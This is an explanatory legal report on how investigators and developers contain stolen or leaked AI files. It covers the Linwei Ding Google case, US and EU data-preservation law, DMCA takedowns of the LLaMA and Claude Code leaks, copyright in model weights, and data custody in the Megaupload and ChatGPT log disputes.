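Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software for the supercomputing data centres where it trains and runs AI models. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began uploading confidential material to a personal Google Cloud account on 21 May 2022 and continued until 2 May 2023. He copied data from Google's files into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection. He did not tell Google that a Beijing startup called Rongshu had offered him the post of chief technology officer in June 2022, or that by the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, in Shanghai.

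The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) alleged that Ding had uploaded more than 500 confidential files and charged him with four counts of trade secret theft. By February 2025, prosecutors alleged more than 1,000 files and had charged him with seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending to benefit a foreign government or knowing that the theft would do so. After the trial, the department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology* put the stolen material at more than 2,000 pages. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales de tecnología* (2026) repeats Reuters's much higher figure of about 14,000 pages, which may cover everything he transferred.

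None of the trade secrets in the charges were model weights. Prosecutors sorted the secrets into seven categories of specifications, design documents and similar material. These covered Google's own AI chips (called TPUs), its systems built on purchased graphics chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work together, and a custom network card. Ding's other files are also unlikely to have included weights, since he copied material by pasting it into a notes app, which is hardly practical for a large model. The legal steps for searching a cloud account would be much the same if it held weights, but leaving the account open would be more dangerous.

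### Five weeks from detection to the account warrant

On 2 December 2023 Ding, who was in China, uploaded more files from Google's network to a second personal account. Google detected this upload, having missed the earlier ones. On 8 December he told a Google investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his work and did not intend to leave Google. He then signed a "Self-Deletion Affidavit" stating that he had searched all his devices and accounts and had "permanently deleted and/or destroyed" every copy of Google's non-public information.

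He had not. The first account still contained more than 1,000 confidential files when the FBI searched it in January. Trial evidence also showed that he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December, which must have been after he signed.

The affidavit was a poor containment measure because nobody checked whether it was true. And if Ding had been honest and deleted everything, investigators would have lost the files that later helped to convict him. Google would have done better to ask him to leave both accounts untouched until an examiner had copied them. It could also have searched its own logs for earlier uploads at once instead of three weeks later.

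That search was prompted by news, on about 29 December, that Ding had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. Google suspended his network access, remotely locked his work laptop and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Its security staff collected the laptop and a mobile device from his home on 4 January 2024. These steps protected Google's network, but Ding could presumably still open his personal accounts on any other computer. Google also hosted those accounts, but prosecutors do not mention any suspension of them in either indictment.

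Ding had a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January. FBI agents searched his home on 6 January and seized his devices. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part Motion to Suppress* (2025), the agents told him he was free to travel but that they were taking his passport. On 13 January they executed a second warrant, for the contents of the two cloud accounts.

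During the week between the two searches, anyone who knew the password could have logged in from another device and deleted the files. Investigators can guard against this with a preservation request. Neither indictment mentions one, but an indictment doesn't have to list every investigative step, so the FBI may well have sent one.

### From a preservation request to a warrant

The rules are in section 2703 of title 18 of the US Code, *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*. An investigation normally goes through these steps:

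1. **Preservation.** Under subsection (f), a government agency asks the provider to preserve "records and other evidence in its possession". The agency does not need a judge's approval, and the law sets no minimum level of suspicion. The provider must keep the data for 90 days, and for another 90 if the agency renews the request. In practice it usually copies the account and sets the copy aside, where the agency cannot yet see it.
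2. **Identification.** With a subpoena, the agency can obtain the customer's name and address, session times, network addresses and payment details. For most other records it needs at least a court order, for which it must offer "specific and articulable facts" showing that the records are relevant and material to a criminal investigation.
3. **The warrant.** To read the contents, agents swear to facts that give probable cause to believe the account holds evidence of a crime, and a judge decides whether to sign the warrant. The statute still allows a subpoena or court order for some stored contents. Investigators generally get a warrant anyway, because a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) that the Constitution requires one for email stored with a provider.
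4. **Disclosure.** The provider exports the data and sends them to the agents, who do not have to be present. Examiners then search them for the material described in the warrant.

An agency can send a preservation request within minutes of identifying the relevant account, while a warrant application may take days to prepare. The 180 days therefore leave plenty of time to get a warrant in a case like Ding's. Once the government has obtained the contents under a warrant, it has its own copy, so the provider's deadline no longer matters.

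The government does not have to tell the subscriber about a warrant, and it will usually want the preservation request kept confidential too. *Digital preservation letters*, a template for such requests, asks the provider not to disclose the request to the subscriber.

The same chapter of the US Code, *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access*, also lets an agency that seeks contents by subpoena or court order require the provider to make a backup copy within two business days. This alternative is less secretive because the customer is entitled to notice and, under *Sec. 2704*, has 14 days to challenge the demand for the contents. A customer whose account is preserved under subsection (f) has no comparable procedure and may never learn that the copy exists.

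### How Ding contested the search

A warrant served on a provider also lets investigators get the data without the suspect's password. They did need passwords for the devices at Ding's home, and the way they got them led to a dispute. Eighteen officers and agents arrived at about 6 a.m. on a Saturday, broke down the door and pointed at least one gun at him. Two agents then questioned him in a car for about three hours without giving him the Miranda warnings, which tell suspects in custody that they have the right to stay silent and to have a lawyer. He gave them his passwords during the questioning.

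Judge Vince Chhabria ruled in June 2025 that Ding had been in custody and suppressed everything he had said, but admitted the contents of Ding's devices. In the judge's view, Ding had given up the passwords voluntarily, and knowing the passwords to one's own phone and computers was not incriminating. He distinguished an earlier case about encrypted drives, in which being able to unlock them would have shown that the suspect knew about the files and controlled them. By that reasoning, a demand for the password to a hidden cloud account would be harder to justify.

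This ruling came more than 17 months after the search. A person who is never charged gets no suppression hearing, but can ask a court to return property under Rule 41(g) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure.

Agents arrested Ding on 6 March 2024, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft Of Artificial Intelligence-Related Trade Secrets*. A jury took three hours to convict him on 29 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). In August, Judge Chhabria acquitted him of economic espionage, finding that no evidence at trial connected Ding's Chinese colleagues to China's government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

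The seven theft convictions stood. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Ding is appealing his conviction.

### Why a preserved account stays open

When a provider preserves an account, it copies the contents and leaves the live account unchanged. The account holder can still log in, download files and share them. Deleting a copied file no longer destroys the evidence, but investigators have to make another request to preserve files added later. A warrant for the contents also gives the government only a copy and leaves the originals in the account.

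Leaving the account usable may be tolerable for a few days if it holds documents like Ding's, because he could already have read them or saved them elsewhere. An account with stolen weights is more urgent, because a customer who also rents processors through it could run the model there for months while the provider preserves a copy for the police.

Investigators often want the account to stay open, because a suspect who is locked out will know that someone is watching. The template letter has a passage for cases where complying might interrupt the service or otherwise alert the user. But stopping the use of a stolen model requires an interruption, so someone has to decide whether that matters more than keeping the suspect unaware.

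Containing the account therefore takes a separate step. The quickest option is usually for the provider to preserve the data and then suspend the account, or to block downloads and stop the rented machines while leaving unrelated files available. In a civil case, a judge can order the person to stay out of the account, as Judge Lin did with Xuechen Li.

Prosecutors may also be able to use forfeiture, the government's power to take property used in a crime. They included a forfeiture claim in both indictments against Ding. Under 21 U.S.C. 853, a judge can restrain such property before anyone files charges. The order can last up to 14 days without notice to the owner, if notice would put the property at risk, and generally up to 90 days after a hearing. The hearing and time limits are safeguards, but it isn't clear that a judge would use this power to lock a cloud account.

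### Whether preservation is a seizure

The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures, and a seizure without a warrant is usually unreasonable unless an exception applies. In *The Fourth Amendment Limits of Internet Content Preservation* (2021), law professor Orin Kerr argued that many preservation requests violate the amendment. He reasons that a provider acts as the government's agent when it copies an account because the government told it to, and that the copying is a seizure because it takes away the owner's control over the data. The owner can still delete the original files, but not the preserved copy.

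Kerr would still allow investigators to freeze an account's contents for a short time while they apply for a warrant, ordinarily if they already have probable cause. The Supreme Court allowed something similar in *Illinois v. McArthur* (2001). Police had good reason to think a man had drugs in his home, and they kept him from going in alone for about two hours while a colleague obtained a warrant.

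The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) makes a similar argument. It accepts that a warrantless seizure can be lawful if there is probable cause and a reasonable likelihood that someone will destroy the evidence while the government applies for a warrant. But it says investigators regularly have tens or hundreds of thousands of accounts preserved in case they need them later, and often take much longer than 90 days to get a warrant.

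The federal appeals court for the western states rejected the constitutional objection in *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), a child sexual exploitation case in which investigators had asked Yahoo and Facebook to preserve the defendant's accounts. A seizure of property requires meaningful interference with the owner's possession, and the court found none because the requests covered only existing data, did not stop Rosenow from using his accounts, and did not let the government read anything without further legal process. The court also noted that he had agreed to terms of service that allowed the companies to comply.

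The court was right that Rosenow lost very little day to day. But it treated possession as access alone, which is a weakness in its reasoning because the purpose of preservation is to keep data even if the owner decides to delete it. No federal appeals court seems to have adopted Kerr's position since then, but *Rosenow* binds only courts in the western states, so judges elsewhere can still decide differently.

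Kerr's rule would probably not have hindered investigators in Ding's case. By 29 December Google had logs of the uploads and knew about the false affidavit, and this evidence would very likely amount to probable cause. The rule would mainly restrict requests that investigators send before they have much reason to suspect anyone.

*Rosenow* also complicates containment, because the court relied partly on the account holder still having access. If the FBI asks a provider to lock an account as well as preserve it, the lock interferes with possession, so it is probably a seizure even in California. Investigators would then need a warrant unless there was a genuine emergency. The Fourth Amendment does not bind a provider that suspends the account on its own initiative, which gives investigators a reason to leave that decision to the company. But if they press the company hard enough, a court may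 treat the suspension as the government's own act.

### Preservation across borders

The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires providers subject to US law to preserve and disclose data they control, even when the servers are abroad. To preserve or obtain data held by a provider outside US jurisdiction, the government normally needs another country's help. The main treaty for this is the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime (the Budapest Convention), which the United States has joined.

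Article 16 of the convention requires each member country to have a quick way to preserve stored data. Under Article 29, one member can ask another to preserve data, and the preservation must last at least 60 days so that the first country has time to formally request the data. A round-the-clock network of contact points handles urgent cases.

Article 19 covers searches, and it goes further than section 2703. Members must let their authorities seize a computer system or storage device, copy data, protect the data's integrity, and "render inaccessible or remove" data in the system they search. The convention's explanatory report gives encryption as one way to make data inaccessible and explains that removal does not mean destruction. The suspect loses the data temporarily, and the authorities can return it when the case ends.

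This power is nearly ideal for stolen weights. The police could image a server, encrypt the weight file and leave the customer's other files in use. But Article 19 covers only systems in the country carrying out the search, not copies elsewhere. Each country decides who must approve the measure and how to contest it, subject to the convention's general requirement to protect human rights.

The European Union has had a more direct tool since 18 August 2026, when Regulation 2023/1543 began to apply. An authority in one member state can send a European Preservation Order straight to a provider's office or legal representative in another. A judge or prosecutor must issue or approve the order, but in some emergencies where lives are at risk, another authority can send it first and seek approval within 48 hours. The provider must preserve the data without undue delay and can be fined up to 2 per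 cent of its worldwide annual turnover for failing to comply.

Authorities can then obtain the data through a European Production Order, which needs a judge's approval if it covers content. The provider normally has ten days to respond, or eight hours in an emergency. The regulation gives people whose data are sought through a production order a right to an effective remedy, but it creates no equivalent right against a preservation order, so anyone contesting one has to rely on national law.

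| Measure | Who approves it | How long it lasts | Does it stop use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US preservation request, section 2703(f) | The requesting agency | 90 days, renewable for another 90 | No |
| Budapest Convention, Article 16 | Depends on national law | Up to 90 days for an order to preserve, renewable if national law allows | No |
| European Preservation Order | A judge or prosecutor | 60 days, plus 30 if needed; longer once authorities have requested the data | No |
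| Budapest Convention, Article 19, making data inaccessible | Depends on national law | No fixed limit in the treaty | Yes, for the data found |

These tools would have been of little use if Ding's files had reached a server in Shanghai, because China is not a party to the Budapest Convention and is unlikely to help the FBI search a Chinese company. In October 2026 the US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities linked to Ding (Hess 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft tied to ex-Google engineer*). Sanctions can make it harder for those companies to do business abroad, but they do not preserve or lock any files the companies may have.

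## LLaMA and other leaked files: takedown after publication

When Linwei Ding copied Google's files to his personal accounts, investigators could find out which accounts to search. Once someone posts a file publicly, strangers may save it on thousands of computers that its developer cannot identify. The developer can still ask websites to stop offering the file, and US copyright law provides a way to do this without going to court. Meta and Anthropic used this process after leaks, while Mistral left its leaked model online.

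### Meta's LLaMA weights

On 24 February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of four language models, to researchers who applied for access and accepted a noncommercial licence. A week later a link to the whole package appeared on the forum 4chan, as *Runaway LLaMA* recounts. The largest model had 65 billion weights, which take up about 130 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each.

The link used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which people who download pieces of a file also send them to one another. Deleting the link from a website does not stop the people who are already sharing the file, and any of them can post a new link. CyberScoop soon found the model easily available through several torrents. Somebody had also asked Meta to add a torrent link to its own GitHub page.

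Users also uploaded LLaMA to GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta asked for its removal. Hugging Face posted a notice titled *Legal issue(s)* on one of the pages, saying it was investigating and inviting both sides to reply in public. The uploader answered that the repository was "merely a dataset dump" and was not meant to infringe anything. The notice made the complaint public and let the uploader respond, but if a host leaves the files up during such a discussion, more people can download them.

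On 20 March a contractor sent Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023) to GitHub about llama-dl, a repository that apparently held a script for downloading the weights, not the weights themselves. By the next day GitHub had disabled llama-dl and its forks (linked copies made by other users), 403 repositories in total. The affected user objected that the content did not qualify for copyright protection, and GitHub restored it. Plagiarism Today's *3 Count* found no sign that Meta took further legal action. Meta has since released newer models under a licence that allows broader use, so it had less reason to pursue the matter.

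### Notice and counter-notice

The takedown procedure comes from section 512 of title 17 of the US Code, part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). A site that hosts files for users can avoid paying damages for those users' copyright infringement if it acts promptly on valid notices and meets other conditions.

The notice must identify the copyrighted work and the material to remove, and state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised. The sender must also declare, under penalty of perjury, that they have authority to act for the copyright owner. The host then has to remove or disable the material "expeditiously", which the statute does not define in hours or days. No judge checks the claim, and the sender does not have to post security.

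To contest the removal, the user sends a counter-notice stating, under penalty of perjury, a good-faith belief that the material was removed by mistake or misidentification. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17*, the user must also give their name, address and telephone number, consent to the jurisdiction of a federal court, and agree to accept legal papers from the claimant. The host forwards the counter-notice to the claimant and must restore the material 10 to 14 business days after receiving it, unless the host first learns that the claimant has sued the user to stop the alleged infringement.

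A takedown works as a temporary restraint only if the user sends a counter-notice. Otherwise, the material can stay offline indefinitely. Many people will hesitate to send one because it identifies them to the claimant, who may sue. A copyright owner who wins can often choose statutory damages, normally $750 to $30,000 per work, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Chapter 5*.

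Even someone with an obvious defence has to wait at least two weeks for the material to be restored, unless the claimant withdraws the takedown notice. By contrast, the 14-day limit on restraining orders issued without notice to the defendant applies even if the defendant does nothing.

### The Claude Code takedown

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic published a version of its coding tool Claude Code with a file that let anyone reconstruct the source code. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) puts the leak at around 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files. The leak did not include the weights of any Claude model. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release and said the leak exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials.

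Copies were on GitHub within hours. Anthropic's lawyers sent GitHub a takedown notice about one repository, nirholas/claude-code, and asserted that most of its forks infringed copyright to the same extent. GitHub disabled the whole network of about 8,100 repositories, according to PiunikaWeb (2026).

GitHub had adopted a rule to prevent this kind of overreach. Its system automatically disables every fork of a disabled repository, although some forks may differ greatly from the original. GitHub's *A Better DMCA Process* therefore told copyright owners to investigate and name each fork, and GitHub promised to separate unnamed forks so they could stay online. But GitHub makes an exception for networks of more than 100 repositories if the sender claims that all or most forks infringe equally. It used this exception for Meta's notice, and again in March 2025 for a notice from Anthropic (2025),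 when it disabled 438 repositories. Anthropic's notice probably concerned an earlier Claude Code leak.

In 2026 the exception affected many people who had copied only files that Anthropic had deliberately published. One developer's fork contained no leaked code, only an edit to a "skill" (a set of instructions for the tool). Another contained skills, examples and documentation. The repository named in the notice was probably in the same fork network as Anthropic's public repository.

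Jenkins (2026), in *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*, reports that Anthropic narrowed its request within hours to one repository and 96 forks, and that GitHub reinstated the others. These were about 8,000 repositories, nearly 99 per cent of those disabled, and their owners did not have to wait out the counter-notice period. Jenkins's title gives 8,100 as the number of notices, but it is the number of repositories disabled.

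Boris Cherny, an Anthropic engineer, said the company had not intended to target legitimate forks. The newsletter writer Gergely Orosz called the notices illegal, but section 512(f) makes a sender pay damages only for knowingly misrepresenting that material infringes. A sender who makes an honest mistake probably owes nothing, so companies have little reason to check thousands of forks before making a claim about them. According to GitHub figures reported by Jenkins, 2,661 notices affected 47,288 repositories in 2025, an average of almost 18 each, which suggests that a single notice often affects many users.

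The notices also failed to remove rewritten versions. Sigrid Jin, a developer, used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to rewrite the core of Claude Code in Python overnight and published the result as Claw-Code, which was still online at the end of April. Copyright protects how someone wrote a program but not what the program does, so an independent rewrite can be lawful. Jenkins doubts that Claw-Code is independent enough, but no court has ruled on this. She also questions Anthropic's own claim, because Claude reportedly wrote about 90 per cent of Claude Code and American copyright requires a human author.

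### Does copyright cover weights?

This requirement is a bigger obstacle for model weights. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a legal guide, explains that training, not a human author, generates the weights. Engineers choose the training data and write the training code, but they don't choose the values of individual weights. The cost of training doesn't help a copyright claim either, because the Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991) that effort without originality earns no copyright. Copyright also excludes methods of operation, and a list of numbers that makes software work is arguably one.

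Developers can answer that people often make protected works with machines. A camera records the image, but the photographer owns the copyright because of choices such as framing and lighting. Copyright also protects the numbers a compiler produces from source code, even though no programmer wrote them by hand. Training a model also involves many human choices about what data to include, how to design the network and which behaviour to reward.

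In the United States, the argument against copyright in ordinary model weights seems stronger than the argument for it, although no court there appears to have decided the question. The comparison with compiled code is weak because a compiler translates a program that a person wrote, so the original expression survives in another form. Weights depend on the engineers' choices but do not express them in a comparable way.

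Other countries may give developers more protection. British law treats the person who made the necessary arrangements for creating a computer-generated work as its author. The European Union protects databases that took substantial investment to compile, and Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* discusses whether weights could qualify. They may not qualify, because a database must consist of independent items that people can access individually, and a single weight means almost nothing without the others.

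A Section 512 takedown can succeed even if the copyright claim is doubtful, because the host normally disables the material without deciding whether copyright exists. The claim is tested only if someone sends a counter-notice, and the developer must then sue or the host will restore the file. If Meta had sued over llama-dl, it would have risked a ruling that its weights had no copyright protection.

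### Trade secrets after publication

Trade secret law doesn't require a human author, so it can protect weights if they are valuable because others don't have them and the owner took reasonable steps to keep them secret. But publication can destroy that secrecy, which removes the basis for restraining people who had no part in the leak.

Courts consider how far the information has spread. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a California appeals court reversed a preliminary injunction against a man who had posted a program for decrypting DVDs. By the time the association asked for the injunction, hundreds of other websites had apparently posted the program too. The court acknowledged that a brief or obscure posting might not destroy a secret. A developer may therefore keep some protection if it gets a file removed within hours, but probably not if it waits until there are several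 popular torrents.

The person who leaked the file can still owe damages, and so can someone who obtained it before it became widely known, if they knew or should have known it was stolen. Meta could also have sued a leaker among its approved researchers for breach of contract, because those researchers had accepted a licence, but people who downloaded the torrent had not accepted it.

A trade secret claim is harder to make when the owner published the file by accident, as Anthropic did with Claude Code. The Defend Trade Secrets Act can cover someone who uses a secret after learning that they received it by accident, but Anthropic had put the file where anyone could download it. Trade secret law also has no equivalent of the section 512 takedown notice, so if a host refuses to remove a file, the owner must go to court.

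### Mistral leaves Miqu online

Around 28 January 2024, a user named Miqu Dev posted a strong new language model on Hugging Face, and a link soon appeared on 4chan. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an old Mistral model. He proposed an edit, titled *Might consider attribution*, to the model's page and, according to VentureBeat, did not demand the model's removal. Many users responded to the edit with praise.

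Mistral had little to gain from a takedown of Miqu. It had already distributed the model "quite openly", in Mensch's words, and was working on better ones. It had also built Miqu by retraining Meta's Llama 2, which would have complicated any claim to own the weights. The leaked version was watermarked, which may have helped Mistral identify the customer.

One commenter objected that an early-access model might have serious flaws, and that Mistral might have had good reasons not to release it. The objection would be much stronger for a model with dangerous abilities, but a takedown might still come too late. In April 2024 Microsoft withdrew its WizardLM 2 model a few hours after publishing it because the researchers had missed a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that by then people had downloaded the model and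 posted it elsewhere.

### Disabling a repository and recognising copies

A host can disable a repository without deleting it by changing the database entry that records who may open it. Visitors then see a notice instead of the files. The files stay in storage, but neither the public nor the owner can download them. The host also has to clear temporary copies from its delivery servers and cancel any download links that still work. To restore access, the host changes the entry back.

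Section 512 does not require the host to preserve the files or related records. The upload record may identify the leaker, and the download log may be the only list of people who took a copy. When sending the takedown notice, a developer should therefore ask the host to save both records, and seek a court order if the host refuses.

To find other copies, the host can use a cryptographic hash, the short string that examiners use to check that evidence hasn't changed. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. The developer can give hosts a leaked file's hash without sharing the file, and the hosts can compare it with the hash of every upload. A match is practically conclusive because two different files are extremely unlikely to share a hash.

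Comparing file hashes could have prevented much of the trouble with the Claude Code takedown. Git, the system underlying GitHub, already identifies each file by a hash of its contents, so GitHub could have searched the 8,100 repositories for the leaked files and left alone those that had none.

An approved researcher could have stored LLaMA in a private repository with Meta's permission, so a hash match does not prove that the uploader did anything wrong. The host should freeze the file and ask the uploader about it before penalizing anyone.

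Hash matching fails as soon as someone changes the file. If a person adds one byte or slightly alters one of LLaMA's 65 billion weights, the file's hash will be completely different, but the model will work just as well. Hash functions are designed to produce unrelated results for similar files, so the host cannot find altered copies by searching for similar hashes.

People often convert model files for ordinary reasons, and any conversion can produce a new hash, which hides the file from a search for the original hash. The Miqu leak was a quantised version, which stores each weight less precisely to save memory, and users then converted it back to a larger format several times. Storing the largest LLaMA model at four bits per weight shrinks it from about 130 gigabytes to about 33, which makes it easier to run.

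An examiner can compare the weights themselves instead. One measure is cosine similarity, which treats the two sets of weights as lists of numbers, *a* and *b*:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of each pair of corresponding weights, and the bottom adjusts for the overall size of the numbers. A quantised copy should score close to 1, while most layers of two separately trained models should score close to 0. This method also catches many copies that someone has trained a little further. But the examiner needs access to both sets of weights, and a thief can rearrange parts of the network without changing its answers, so the examiner may have to undo that first. Neither method will recognise a model uploaded in an encrypted archive.

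### The Binance theft and worldwide freezing orders

Stolen cryptocurrency can also cross borders in minutes, but it is much easier to contain than a copied file. According to The Block, Binance put its losses at about $6.3 billion after hackers stole from the exchange around 29 October 2026. By the time the US Justice Department blamed a North Korean group in November, US authorities and private companies had frozen more than $2.7 billion, or about 43 per cent of Binance's figure. The department had court authorisation to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion of that, as The Korea Times' *US obtains court approval to seize, restrain over $1.2 bil. stolen* reports.

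The issuers of some tokens, including the main ones tied to the US dollar, can block an address so that its holder cannot move the tokens. An exchange can also lock an account when stolen coins arrive there. The department credits "private-sector partners", which may include both issuers and exchanges. Bitcoin has no issuer, so its holders can keep moving it until it reaches a business willing to block it.

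The law firm Gibson Dunn, which advises Binance, also obtained a worldwide freezing order from the courts of the Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial centre. English courts developed this type of order, which forbids the people it names or describes from disposing of assets in any country. A judge often grants it without first hearing from the other side, and the applicant normally promises to compensate people for losses if the order turns out to be wrong. Anyone affected can ask the court to change or lift it.

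The order was dated 18 November. Protos reports that Gibson Dunn sent it to addresses holding roughly 23,500 bitcoin by making tiny payments to them. This did not freeze the coins. The order is mainly useful against exchanges and other businesses the court can reach, because they risk contempt if they knowingly help move the money. The firm says it will keep updating a list of about 26,000 linked addresses so that businesses know which ones to block.

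Blocking stolen coins works because the public ledger lets a holder spend each coin only once, so the thief cannot use a coin that a company has blocked. If companies block 43 per cent of the stolen money, the thief has 43 per cent less to spend.

A freezing order can't contain a copied weight file in the same way. No public ledger shows where the copies are, no issuer can block them, and their holders can use them without going through an exchange. If a court had frozen 43 per cent of the copies of LLaMA, anyone with one of the others could still have run the model and made more copies.

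## Megaupload and the ChatGPT logs: holding data that belong to others

Authorities who seize a server or lock an account usually also take control of files that belong to people with no part in the case. Someone then has to store those files, pay for the storage, and decide who may open them and when the owners get them back. American courts have faced these problems in the prosecution of the file-storage site Megaupload, which began in 2012, and in The New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI. Neither case involved stolen model weights, but a cloud account containing them would raise the same problems.

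### Carpathia pays for 1,103 servers

On 19 January 2012 US prosecutors unsealed an indictment accusing Megaupload and its founder, Kim Dotcom, of copyright infringement, racketeering and money laundering. Agents took the site's rented servers offline to copy evidence from them. The service shut down, and millions of customers lost access to their files, including files that did not infringe copyright.

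Carpathia Hosting, an American company, owned 1,103 of the servers. Its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Emergency Motion for Protective Order* (2012) gives their contents as about 25 petabytes (25 million gigabytes), or 28 by the company's own count. The agents copied some servers and parts of others in about a week and left the machines where they were. Copying all of them would have taken about 22,000 person-hours, according to the US government's *Response of the United States to Non-Party Kyle Goodwin's Motion* (2012). That is roughly eleven people working full time for a year. On 27 January prosecutors wrote that they had finished and that the hosting companies could start deleting data on 2 February.

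Carpathia would normally have wiped the machines and rented them to someone else. But Megaupload wanted the data for its defence and for its customers, the film studios' association (the MPAA) wanted them for possible lawsuits, and EFF wanted lawful users to get their files back. Megaupload offered to take over the servers, but the government and the MPAA objected. Carpathia, which could not log in to read the data, therefore went on paying more than $9,000 a day to keep the servers in a powered and networked data centre. By 20 March, when it asked the court for help, it had spent nearly half a million dollars.

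Storage became much cheaper once the machines no longer had to be ready to run. Carpathia moved them to its own data centre for $65,000 and expected to pay about $37,000 a month there. QTS bought Carpathia in 2015, and its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Renewed Motion for Protective Order* (2015) puts the cost at about $5,760 a month. These figures leave out what Carpathia lost by not using the hardware, which had a book value of $1.25 million in 2012.

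Carpathia gave Judge Liam O'Grady three options. He could make the parties take the servers and compensate Carpathia, make them pay for moving and storage, or let Carpathia wipe the servers after giving people a short time to copy what they needed. The judge said he was "sympathetic" and told everyone to negotiate, promising a decision if they failed. The negotiations failed, and he had still not decided five years later.

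### Kyle Goodwin asks for his videos

Kyle Goodwin ran a small business that filmed high school sports in Ohio. He had paid €79.99 for two years of Megaupload's premium service, which he used to exchange large video files with his crews. He also kept backups on a hard drive, but it failed the same month as the raid. *Petition for Writ of Mandamus on Behalf of Kyle Goodwin* (Davis, Stoltz and colleagues, 2017) recounts that when he tried to download his copies from Megaupload, he could not get past the welcome screen.

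In May 2012 Goodwin filed a motion under Rule 41(g) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure. The rule lets anyone harmed by an unlawful search and seizure, or by "the deprivation of property", ask a court for the property's return, even if they are not a defendant. The judge must hear evidence on any facts that matter to the decision, and can return property on conditions that keep it available for later proceedings. Before a trial, courts consider four factors:

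- whether the government showed callous disregard for the person's constitutional rights
- whether the person has an interest in the property and needs it
- whether the person would suffer irreparable injury without it
- whether some other legal remedy would be adequate.

The government answered that it had nothing to return. It had not kept any servers, and the data it had copied did not include Goodwin's videos. It did not oppose his getting access, but suggested that he hire a forensic expert and reimburse Carpathia. It said that if he had lost money, he could sue Megaupload or Carpathia for breach of contract. It argued that the judge could not make it pay because of sovereign immunity, which shields the government from claims for money unless Congress has allowed them. It also opposed using Megaupload's frozen funds, because that money might go to the victims of the alleged crimes.

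The government was probably right about the rule, since several appeals courts have limited it to property that the government holds. But its alternatives were worth little to Goodwin. At a hearing covered by Computerwoche, a prosecutor pointed out that under Megaupload's terms, customers stored data at their "sole risk". The company's money was also frozen. Finding one man's videos among 1,103 servers would have cost more than he could afford. His lawyers also argued that the government had created the problem by cutting off access and then blocking the funds needed to restore it.

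In October 2012 Judge O'Grady wrote that he could not reach a conclusion "without an evidentiary hearing", according to a filing by Megaupload (2012). He had still not held one by April 2017, when Goodwin asked a federal appeals court to order him to rule. TorrentFreak's *Appeals Court Won't Help Megaupload User to Get His Files Back* reports that the court refused because it did not find that the judge "has refused to adjudicate the matter". The court left Goodwin free to try again, but no later ruling on his files seems to be public.

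Goodwin had a right to ask for his property, but no one had to answer him by a set deadline. When officers seize property under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, by contrast, the owner gets a hearing within seven days.

### LeaseWeb deletes and Cogent repairs

LeaseWeb, a Dutch company that also hosted Megaupload's data, kept 630 servers for a year at its own expense, then erased them in February 2013 and put them back to use. iTnews' *'Data massacre' as Megaupload files deleted* reports that Dutch investigators had taken another 60 servers and shipped them to the United States.

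LeaseWeb said it had received no requests to keep or open the data, according to Firstpost's *Dotcom 'in tears' after Megaupload files deleted* (2013). Dotcom said his lawyers had asked several times and that the company wiped the servers without warning, according to SiliconANGLE (2013). A written agreement with an expiry date could have prevented this dispute, and would have given customers a date by which to object.

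Data can be lost even if nobody deletes them. QTS warned in 2015 that the old Carpathia disks were likely to fail at a high rate. At another host, Cogent, sixteen drives had become unreadable by 2016. TorrentFreak (2017) reports that Judge O'Grady approved a plan for Cogent's drives in March 2017. An independent firm, DriveSavers, would repair and copy them, and the film and music industry groups would pay. The drives would then go back to Cogent, and nobody could read the data without another court order.

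This was a much better arrangement than the one at Carpathia, because it settled who would do the work, who would pay and who could look at the data. But it still hampered the defence, because the judge refused Megaupload's request to use its own data for the litigation, and its lawyers would have to return to him for permission. The reported terms also gave customers no way to retrieve their files.

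### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times and other newspapers accuse OpenAI of infringing their copyrights, partly by letting ChatGPT reproduce their articles. The output logs, which record ChatGPT's answers, could help prove or disprove this. But OpenAI normally erases a chat within 30 days after a user deletes it.

In January 2025 the newspapers asked Magistrate Judge Ona Wang to make OpenAI keep everything. She refused, but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. She still had no clear answer months later, so her *Order* (2025) of 13 May required OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user requested their deletion or a privacy law required it. The order applied only to future deletions and had no end date.

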